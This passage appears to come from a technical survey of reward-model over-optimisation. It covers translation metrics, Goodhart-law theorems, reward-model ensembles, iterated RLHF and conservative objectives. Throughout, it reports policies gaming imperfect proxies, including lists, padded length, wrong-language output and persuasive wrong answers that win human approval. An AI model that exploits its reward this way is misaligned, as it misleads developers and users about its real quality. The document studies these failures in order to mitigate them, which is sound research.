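Related scorers have a shared error, which shifts their scores in the same direction, perhaps because they were trained on similar ratings or built on the same language model. Each scorer also has an error of its own.

Suppose a system draws 20 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. For illustration, suppose also that the three parts of the score are independent and normal, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.5 for each kind of error. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the selected candidate's score is on average 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 above the mean. Each part contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance, so 1.32 comes from quality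 and 0.66 from each kind of error.

A second metric with the same shared error scores the winner 1.98 above average, of which 1.32 is quality and 0.66 is shared error. The second metric's own error averages zero because that metric was not used to choose the winner. Switching to another metric therefore removes only half of the exaggeration. Human raters who made neither error would find a gain of 1.32.

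Averaging two such metrics before choosing halves the variance of the own error, and averaging a very large number removes it:

| Score used to choose | Gain in that score | Gain on a related metric with no part in the choice | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.32 |
| Average of two | 2.47 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| Average of very many | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.52 |
| Perfect scorer | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |

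Averaging the metrics improves the choice, but it cannot reach the 1.87 of a perfect scorer because the shared error remains. It also makes the outside metric slightly more misleading. With each metric's own error gone, selection acts more strongly on what is left, including the shared error, so the amount by which the outside metric overstates the improvement grows from 0.66 to 0.76. With very many metrics, the average and the outside metric agree exactly, and both overstate the improvement by half.

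These gains are relative to an average sample, but developers usually compare with greedy or beam-search output, which tends to be better. Suppose the greedy translation is 1.32 better than an average sample and the metrics' errors in scoring it average zero. The selected translation is then no better than the greedy one, but it still scores 1.32 higher on the metric used to choose it and 0.66 higher on the related metric. Kovacs and colleagues found this pattern when professional translators compared single-metric selection with Gemini's greedy output.

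### When quality can fall

In this model, quality never falls, no matter how hard one optimises. The regressional formula of Gao and colleagues applies, with "error" covering both kinds, so the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in the score. The formula also holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within a narrow range. In the example, the fraction is one half, and choosing from 1,000 candidates instead of 20 would raise the score gain to 4.58 and the quality gain to 2.29.

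Gao and colleagues use this result to interpret the coefficient *a* in their scaling laws. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to *d*, so its slope minus *a* measures the ordinary regressional loss. This loss does not explain the later decline in gold score.

One possibility is rare but very large errors. Suppose that quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and that the scorer is exactly right except that it gives 10 extra points to one candidate in 1,000. The table shows the winner's average quality when the overrated candidates are as good as the others and when their quality is 3 points lower.

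| Number of candidates | Overrated candidates of ordinary quality | Overrated candidates of poor quality |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

Quality rises and then falls in both columns, but it drops below the average candidate's only in the second. In general, if a scorer's errors are independent of quality, improving a candidate never lowers its chance of winning, so the winner is on average at least as good as a random candidate. Independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection, but selection makes the text worse than an average sample only if the scorer particularly overrates bad text. Tan and colleagues' Icelandic experiment resembles the second column, since Chinese output was rare, useless to the reader and highly scored.

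Training can also make the errors themselves larger. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, to which Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the declines they found. Best-of-n draws all its candidates from one distribution, so the variances in the model stay fixed. Training instead shifts the policy towards unfamiliar text, where overrated answers need not be rare.

### Neglected features

A scorer may also ignore something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, the world has several attributes, and a person benefits from more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. A machine then maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

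If the process settles, every neglected attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further and spend the resources on the proxy. Whether this harms the person depends on the trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for every incomplete proxy, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the neglected attributes must be able to fall far enough. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns on every attribute guarantee the first condition.

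Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality. The starting values below are invented, and no attribute can go below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
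|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Equal shares | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement were low, then falls below its starting value. The loss is limited here because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero, and text quality probably has a lower limit too.

The rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues fits the model fairly well, since the policy's answers traded accuracy and concision for completeness. Wrong-language translations fit less well. MetricX and CometKiwi do not account for the requested language, but using the right language does not use up a resource that the system needs for a high score. The metrics must also have scored some wrong-language output above output in the requested language.

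Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which an incomplete proxy is safe. If the machine must leave the attributes the proxy omits unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. Alternatively, a person can keep revising the proxy so that it contains the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. This works if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly between revisions. The second result supports retraining reward models, but it assumes that the person knows which attributes matter most at each stage.

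### Proxies that never point the wrong way

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when a simpler proxy can leave out details without ever rewarding a change for the worse. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, one policy earns more proxy reward and the other earns more true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is worth more than cleaning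 the other two rooms, but the proxy favours cleaning the other two.

The robot has only eight possible policies. Language models and translation systems assign probabilities, which can vary continuously, and this changes which proxies can be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all those in some small region, and the true reward is not constant, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

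A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still rank two policies in the wrong order. A policy's average reward weights each response's score by its probability, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Suppose that three responses have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average reward of 1.5 and a true quality of 1. A policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both, so its true quality is higher but its reward is lower.

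A reward model can therefore be hackable even if it ranks every pair of responses correctly. The conflict in this example is harmless, though, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, and unlimited training would end at the same best response under either reward.

With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this part of the original paper. If one plots each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line, because then a second reward can only keep the order of the policies, reverse it or make them all equal.

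Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. Since no reward model or translation metric matches human judgement exactly, practically all of them are hackable, and the theorem does not help predict which will fail. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy with learned rewards in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

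### The path that training takes

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) examine when training runs into such a conflict. They also represent a policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each state. In a finite environment, the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards differ.

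Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle to the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, training can continue only by moving along it, which may lower the true reward. For example, suppose the proxy rewards walking north-east, the true reward is for walking north, and a wall forces the walker to turn east-south-east. The proxy reward still rises, because the walker moves further east than south, but the true reward falls. A smaller angle between the rewards makes such a turn less likely, while further optimisation leads to more faces and more turns.

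Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the decline is in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They made proxies of varying accuracy by blending the true reward with an unrelated one. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, so even full optimisation of an imperfect proxy was often harmless. The percentage depends on how they chose the proxies and environments, so it is not an estimate for language models.

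The geometry also gives a stopping rule. As training proceeds, it gains less proxy reward for each unit of distance. If the angle between the rewards is at most θ, training should stop once this rate falls below sin θ times the highest possible rate. For θ = 30°, that means half the highest rate, and for 10° about 17%. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than θ. Expert judgements could help estimate the angle, although ratings of finished translations would cover only a few points in a very large space of policies.

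### The information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

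They define catastrophe by comparison with an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. Such an agent is useless but fairly safe, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. A capable agent that pursues an unrelated goal is likely to do much worse. The safety threshold V lies between these two levels, and performance below V counts as catastrophic. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least

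(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent has of achieving any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with a probability of V for "yes" and the other with a probability close to the true reward that an agent with an unrelated goal would earn.

Suppose V is 0.5, the other probability is 0.01 and p is one in a million. D is then 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 35 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected.

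Marklund and colleagues expect far larger requirements in practice. They estimate that specifying one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on the information needed to find a safe outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to describe an outcome completely. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem does not determine.

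The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one tells us nothing about another. An extension allows groups of outcomes with the same reward, but Marklund and colleagues argue that reaching a given group may be as unlikely as reaching a given outcome. The independence assumption fits reward models and translation metrics poorly, because they are useful only insofar as judgements of old text carry over to new text.

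Their last theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation with which an agent does better than the uninformed agent. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in the actual environment. The theorem does not identify the proxy or the right amount of optimisation, but it is consistent with the early gains seen in most over-optimisation experiments.

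*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also proves that catastrophe is possible under certain conditions, but notes that calculating its probability would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. Not knowing this also limits how well any of these theorems can predict what will happen with a particular reward model or metric.

### Differences between the two fields

The model of shared errors describes selection from a fixed set of candidates better than it describes training, and translation researchers rely on selection more often. Selection leaves the system unchanged, but training can make a rare mistake the system's normal output, as it did with the hotel review. This difference comes from the method rather than the field, since developers also use best-of-n with reward models and train translation systems on metrics.

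Translation also has a source text, which rules out most possible outputs. A request for advice has many good answers that differ in length, tone and content, so a policy has more freedom to drift towards whatever the scorer overrates. The source also makes drastic failures easier to detect, because a language check or a word-alignment score can show that the output has little to do with it. But the source restrains the system only if the score depends on it. BLEURT compares the translation only with a reference, and MetricX takes the source as input but still gave good scores to output in the wrong language. Summaries have a source as well, yet Stiennon and colleagues' policy still over-optimised its reward model.

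Translation researchers can check finished systems better than RLHF researchers can, because they have human references and WMT's annual human comparisons of many systems. Word-overlap scores, which measure how closely a system's output matches the references, are crude, but their errors differ from those of learned metrics. People also agree more about the goal in translation. Professional translators can mark a wrong number as an error, while chatbot users may approve of flattery that doesn't help them.

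Reward-model research has better evidence than translation research of how quality changes as optimisation increases, because gold-model experiments measure quality at many strengths of optimisation. However, those measurements come from another model. WMT's ratings come from people but usually cover only the final version of a system.

Finally, translation metrics are used both as optimisation targets and to rank systems publicly. When a team optimises for COMET, it also changes its position in any ranking that uses COMET or a related metric. A reward model's score usually stays inside the company, so inflation there misleads the developers more than the public. This difference is shrinking because language-model judges are now used both to train and to evaluate chatbots. Liu and colleagues also note in their statistical survey of RLHF that paired comparisons underlie both the training and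 the public rankings based on votes.

### A true decline or an inflated score

The main cases divide into true declines, which are over-optimisation in the strict sense, and scores that are merely inflated:

| Case | Evidence about quality | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries trained on an early reward model | Human preferences at several strengths | True decline |
| Gold-model experiments | A larger reward model at many strengths | Decline by that model's standard |
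| DPO and related methods | GPT-4's preferences at several strengths | Decline by GPT-4's standard |
| Medical answers trained with a weak judge | An external benchmark during training | Loss of a quarter of the gain |
| English-to-German training on BLEURT | Other metrics during training, and the repeated review | True decline |
| LLaMAX trained on MetricX | Output language before and after | True decline |
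| Icelandic reranking | Word overlap at several sample sizes, and Chinese output | True decline for most models |
| Persuasive wrong answers | Correctness before and after training | Inflated human approval |
| MBR decoding with one metric on Gemini | Professional translators, one sample size | Inflated score |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human ratings of the finished system | Inflated rank |

The clear declines in translation are all failures that a reader would notice at once. Milder failures may have gone undetected, because none of these translation studies collected human ratings at several strengths of optimisation. Without measurements from different stages of training, it is also hard to tell where the GPT-4o update fits.

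Two apparent declines reported by Freitag and colleagues are ambiguous. Translators rated MBR decoding with a weak system, and QE reranking with a stronger one, below beam search. But even a scorer with only independent errors could choose translations that were better than an average sample and still worse than beam search output. Ratings of translations selected from fewer samples would have been needed to tell whether stronger selection lowered quality.

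## Ensembles and retrained reward models

If over-optimisation comes from errors in the scorer, one remedy is to change the scorer. Developers can combine several reward models, hoping their errors differ, or retrain the reward model on the kind of text the policy now produces. Retraining usually requires new human judgements, but combining models does not.

### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models trained for the same task. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for doing so. If rᵢ(x, y) is the score that the i-th of k reward models gives response y to prompt x, the combined reward is one of the following:

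mean: (1/k) × the sum of the rᵢ(x, y)

minimum: the lowest of the rᵢ(x, y)

penalised mean: the mean of the rᵢ(x, y) − λ × their variance

Suppose three reward models score three responses, and λ is 0.5. The scores are invented:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.60 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
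| C | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.6 | 1.23 |

Response B exploits a fault in model 1, and the resulting error is so large that B still has the highest mean. Using the minimum selects A, and using the penalised mean selects C. If C is a good answer that model 3 underrates, using the minimum is too cautious. Coste and colleagues regard only the minimum and the penalised mean as conservative, because a single model's error can still distort the ordinary mean.

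The two conservative rules are sensitive to the scale and zero point of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a given λ becomes a stronger penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point. If model 3 scored every response two points lower, its score would always be the minimum, and the other two models would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero.

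### Ensembles tested against a gold model

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same 46,000 comparisons. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which changed the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

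Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, the ensembles achieved gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%, though the paper's abstract rounds this down to 70%. Neither conservative rule led to over-optimisation with clean or noisy labels, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The proxies disagreed much more with one another after training on noisy labels, so the ensemble probably had more individual error to remove.

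The results with PPO were less clear-cut. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced the decline in gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, and the policy then finished with a much lower gold score. These runs all lasted 3,000 steps, however, so they do not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty achieves no more than stopping early.

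Disagreement between the proxies helps to explain why the penalised mean works. With noisy labels, the variance of the proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained against the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained against the penalised mean. Training against the mean moved the policy towards responses that some proxies scored much higher than others.

Four-member ensembles did noticeably better than three-member ones, but a fifth member added little. Ensembles also improved on single models when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Like any gold-model experiment, this one could not detect mistakes that the proxies inherited from the gold model.

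### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences and varied pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which the underlying language model learns from ordinary text before it is fine-tuned on comparisons. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), with different initial weights and different samples of text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. An ensemble of five could therefore contain models with different pretraining or models that differed only in fine-tuning.

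The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation, and summarising news articles without factual errors. For the first two, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For the third, they learned to judge whether one text follows from another.

On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of 64 new summaries. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 26% of the time.

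The scores also show how much error the models shared. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 points on average. The gain was 1.96 points when models with the same pretraining scored the summaries, and 1.68 when models with different pretraining did. The gap between 1.96 and 1.68 reflects errors that come from shared pretraining, which an ensemble cannot remove if its members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds. Even 1.68 may be too high, because all the models learned from the same human comparisons.

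The next table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy. The judge was a larger T5 reward model, and the ensembles used the mean.

| Scorer (3 billion parameters per model) | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

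The judge had been trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was judging, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on them. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single models. For summaries, but not for assistant replies, its ratings showed a significant advantage for ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

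Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did as well as the conservative rules or better. The conservative rules did slightly better only on summaries scored by the smaller models. Most of Coste and colleagues' results come from even smaller reward models, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different data and labels.

Ensembles helped in reinforcement learning too. These are the larger T5 model's average scores for Reddit summaries after training against 770-million-parameter reward models:

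| Strength of KL penalty | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score in the first two columns, a sign of over-optimisation, but raised it in the third. With the 220-million-parameter reward models, even the ensemble with different pretraining over-optimised, and its score fell from −0.34 to −0.82. PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation than the T5 judge did.

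Some faults remained in every ensemble. In the human comparisons of assistant replies, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained a list, so people showed no preference for lists. After reinforcement learning with three of the five individual reward models, or with the ensemble of all five, about half of the policy's replies contained one. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contain a factual error. The ensembles helped little on that task, and different pretraining made little difference.

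Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from that data. Suppose slightly longer summaries won more often in the training comparisons. Five reward models might favour length to different degrees, but all five would score an absurdly long summary highly. Taking the lowest of the five scores would not help, because it would also rise with length. Shared error therefore limits an ensemble of reward models, just as it limits the combined translation metrics used in MBR decoding.

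### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take five times as much memory as one, and pretraining each of them from scratch is far more expensive than fine-tuning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared two ways to save memory. Let M be the number of parameters in the main network, L the number in the final layer that outputs the score, and A the number in a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter. An ensemble of k models then needs the following number of parameters:

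separate models: k(M + L)

one network with k final layers: M + kL

one network with k adapters and k final layers: M + kL + kA

The last two are barely larger than a single model, because L and A are tiny compared with M, but their members may be too similar. Members that differ only in the final layer all base their scores on the same features of the text. Adapters let each member alter those features slightly.

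Zhang and colleagues used ensembles of three members and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In best-of-n sampling, the adapter ensemble did as well as separate models. After PPO, policies trained with the adapter ensemble averaged 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, against 4.20 for policies trained with the ensemble of final layers. The reported uncertainties are 0.12 and 0.10, so the adapters may not be better. The adapter ensemble also used its two sets of training comparisons in separate stages, which might have affected the result.

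Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, found that an ensemble may need only separate final layers, not separate models. They gave one 1.3-billion-parameter network three final layers, took the lowest score, and compared it with three separate models in a gold-model experiment. Both ensembles avoided most of the decline in gold score that a single model produced, and their gold scores were similar. The shared network needed only one pass through the data, while the separate models needed three. However, the separate models probably shared a good deal of error too, since the experiment did not vary their pretraining.

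Adapters do not guarantee diversity either. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five adapters and measured how much they disagreed as a policy over-optimised. Disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats, while the policy was still improving, so it did not clearly separate good responses from the over-optimised ones that appeared between about 50 and 100 nats.

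To make the members differ, the researchers stacked the adapters' weights into one matrix and rewarded a high value of

(sum of the matrix's singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares).

For two adapters that each have a single row of weights of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. With this extra term, disagreement rose more gradually and better indicated how far the policy had gone. Reward-model accuracy on summaries was 69.7% with or without the term, so accuracy on held-out comparisons again did not reflect a difference that mattered in training.

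Training against the mean score of these more diverse adapters still led to over-optimisation. Subtracting a penalty based on the standard deviation of their scores removed the decline in gold score over the range tested. The method trained only 1.25% to 4.53% of each reward model's parameters. The extra training term makes the adapters' weights differ, but they could still all make the same mistake, such as overrating lists.

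Another method, WARM, averages the weights of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) gives six as the recommended number of models. If the models differed only in a linear final layer, averaging their weights would give the same result as averaging their scores. With whole networks, the models must start from the same pretrained weights, which rules out the source of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), weight averaging did not stop PPO from amplifying a bias that the reward models shared. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that instead route each input to specialised parts of a larger network, which generally makes scoring slower.

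### Retraining on the policy's own responses

An ensemble adds no preference data beyond the original comparisons. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and optimise the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. The researchers repeated most of the experiments with eight random seeds.

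They varied what each round carried over from earlier ones:

| Component | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | only the newest, all so far, or a fixed-size sample from every round |
| Reward models | only the newest, the mean or minimum of all so far, or their averaged weights |
| Policy | continue from the last one, start part of the way back, or restart from the original |

Training a new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting from the original policy was the best combination. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at divergences above about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

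Keeping all the comparisons also increases their number, from 1,000 in the first round to 4,000 in the last. But the extra data cannot explain the whole improvement, because reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than those of the first round. It therefore matters which responses the comparisons cover. Fully separating the two effects would require a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses, which Wolf and colleagues do not report.

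With the 70-million-parameter models, combining old and new reward models was no better than using the newest alone. With 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum of their scores improved results substantially and came close to the results of training on all the comparisons.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst. Over-optimised policies were hard to repair, and their responses became less varied, so the next round had less to learn from. In the third and fourth rounds, the average gold score never rose above zero. Starting from a point between the previous policy and the initial one gave steady improvement on average, but the most over-optimised runs did not recover.

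This result casts doubt on Gao and colleagues' formula for retraining, which assumes that each round continues from the last. Restarting each round worked better here, but its gains still shrank over time. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps per round with a very weak KL penalty, so the formula might fit better if each round stopped before its peak.

Average scores also made the reward models look more reliable than they were. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, after giving both the same mean and variance. The gap between the distributions widened again at high divergences in every round, and it widened fastest in the first.

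Four rounds would take 4,000 new human labels if people replaced the gold model. That is far fewer than the 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, but these were very small models, and real labellers are less consistent than a gold model. A developer also can't collect all the labels in advance, because the responses for each round do not exist until the previous round ends. Restarting also takes more computation, because the reward model trains on all the data so far, which adds up to 10,000 comparisons over four rounds instead of 4,000, and the policy trains from the beginning in each round.

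### Updating the reward model at every step

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every training step without new labels. The reward model receives both the response and the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors that the policy computes as it processes the text. A small added module extracts information from these vectors and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. The weight on the policy's information starts at zero and increases during training.

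After each policy update, R2M takes a group of responses to the same prompt and treats the one with the highest reward as preferred to the one with the lowest. It uses these pairs to train only the reward model's added module and final scoring layer. Responses become more alike as training proceeds, so R2M adds a loss term to keep their scores apart.

Huang and colleagues added R2M to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares responses with a baseline's. The win rate rose by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points and the length-corrected win rate by 2.9 to 6.1, so longer responses may account for part of the gain. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose by 6.3 points.

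This method's weakness is that the reward model supplies its own labels. If it wrongly scores lists higher, it will often label a response with a list as the better one, and training on those labels will increase the bias. The policy's hidden states may help the reward model interpret unfamiliar text, but they contain no new evidence about what people want. The benchmark gains are encouraging, but they do not show that R2M can correct an error the reward model starts with. Fresh comparisons in iterated RLHF can correct such an error, as long as the labellers do not share it.

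### Forecasting the effect of an edit

A developer who has identified a fault may prefer to edit the reward model directly. *HARVE* (2026) describes an edit to the final layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the response's features. The method collects pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers a response that exploits a known fault. It averages the difference in features between the bad and good responses across these pairs, then removes the component of the layer's weights that lies along this average difference. This avoids full retraining but requires examples of the fault.

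Repairing a known fault does not ensure that the policy will improve, as the retraining of COMET on altered numbers showed in translation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, developed a way to predict an edit's effect without running reinforcement learning. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and both the old and the new reward model score them. For any measurable feature of the responses, such as length, the forecast is

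change in the feature ≈ κ × covariance of the feature with (new score − old score),

where the covariance is calculated within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The factor κ depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps. Suppose that four responses have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the edit changes their scores by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The covariance is positive, so responses should become longer, even if the developer meant to change only the score for headings and the longer responses simply had more of them.

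To test the forecasts, the researchers made eight edited reward models that rewarded headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than the original did. A ninth, the placebo, went through the same retraining but kept the original rewards. They then continued training six partly trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps with each of the nine reward models separately. They fixed every forecast before these 54 runs began. Two of the edits made many responses run to the length limit, so the main analysis excludes those two edits under a rule set in advance.

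For the other six edits, the forecast predicted the same direction for all six copies in 20 changes in formatting features, and it was right about all 20. It also explained 82% of the variation in how much headings, list markers and length changed. A more obvious method, deleting a feature from a response and measuring how much the score falls, explained only 50%, mainly because it missed the changes in length.

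Wang and colleagues also tried to forecast over-optimisation itself, measured as the gap between the proxy score and the average score of two stronger reward models. In the first 20 to 30 steps, the forecast ranking of the six edits by their effect on the gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits forecast to do best tended to do worst. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking also reversed. The covariance describes the current policy's responses, so it can change as the policy changes.

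The forecasts held up better when the researchers replaced the original reward model, trained on 3,000 comparisons, with one of three trained on 20,000 or 80,000. Using values of κ from the earlier runs, the forecast explained 66% of the variation in formatting and length. It correctly predicted that all three replacements would reduce the gap and raise the stronger models' scores, with the largest reduction from the model trained on 80,000 comparisons. The ranking was the same after 200 steps. Formatting and length still increased under all three replacements, so more data did not remove the policy's incentive to increase them.

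Forecasting needs no fresh labels, but predicting the effect on quality requires a better judge than the reward model being repaired, and any error the judge shares with that model will distort the forecast. All the tests used one small policy. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the forecast at checkpoints during training and tracking the KL divergence, particularly after an edit that lowers the score for something the policy already does often. In their experiments, policies changed most after such edits.

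## Conservative objectives

A developer can also keep the reward model as it is and change what the policy maximises. Conservative objectives discount the reward for responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge, or limit how much probability the policy can give them. These objectives usually need no new comparisons, so their success depends on how well they identify those responses.

### How the KL penalty treats a rare exploit

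The standard conservative objective is the reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β. The policy that maximises it multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

Take a prompt with two possible responses, an honest answer and an exploit that the reward model overrates. If the starting policy writes the exploit with probability q, and the exploit scores Δ points above the honest answer, the best policy writes it with probability

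q e^(Δ/β) / (1 − q + q e^(Δ/β)).

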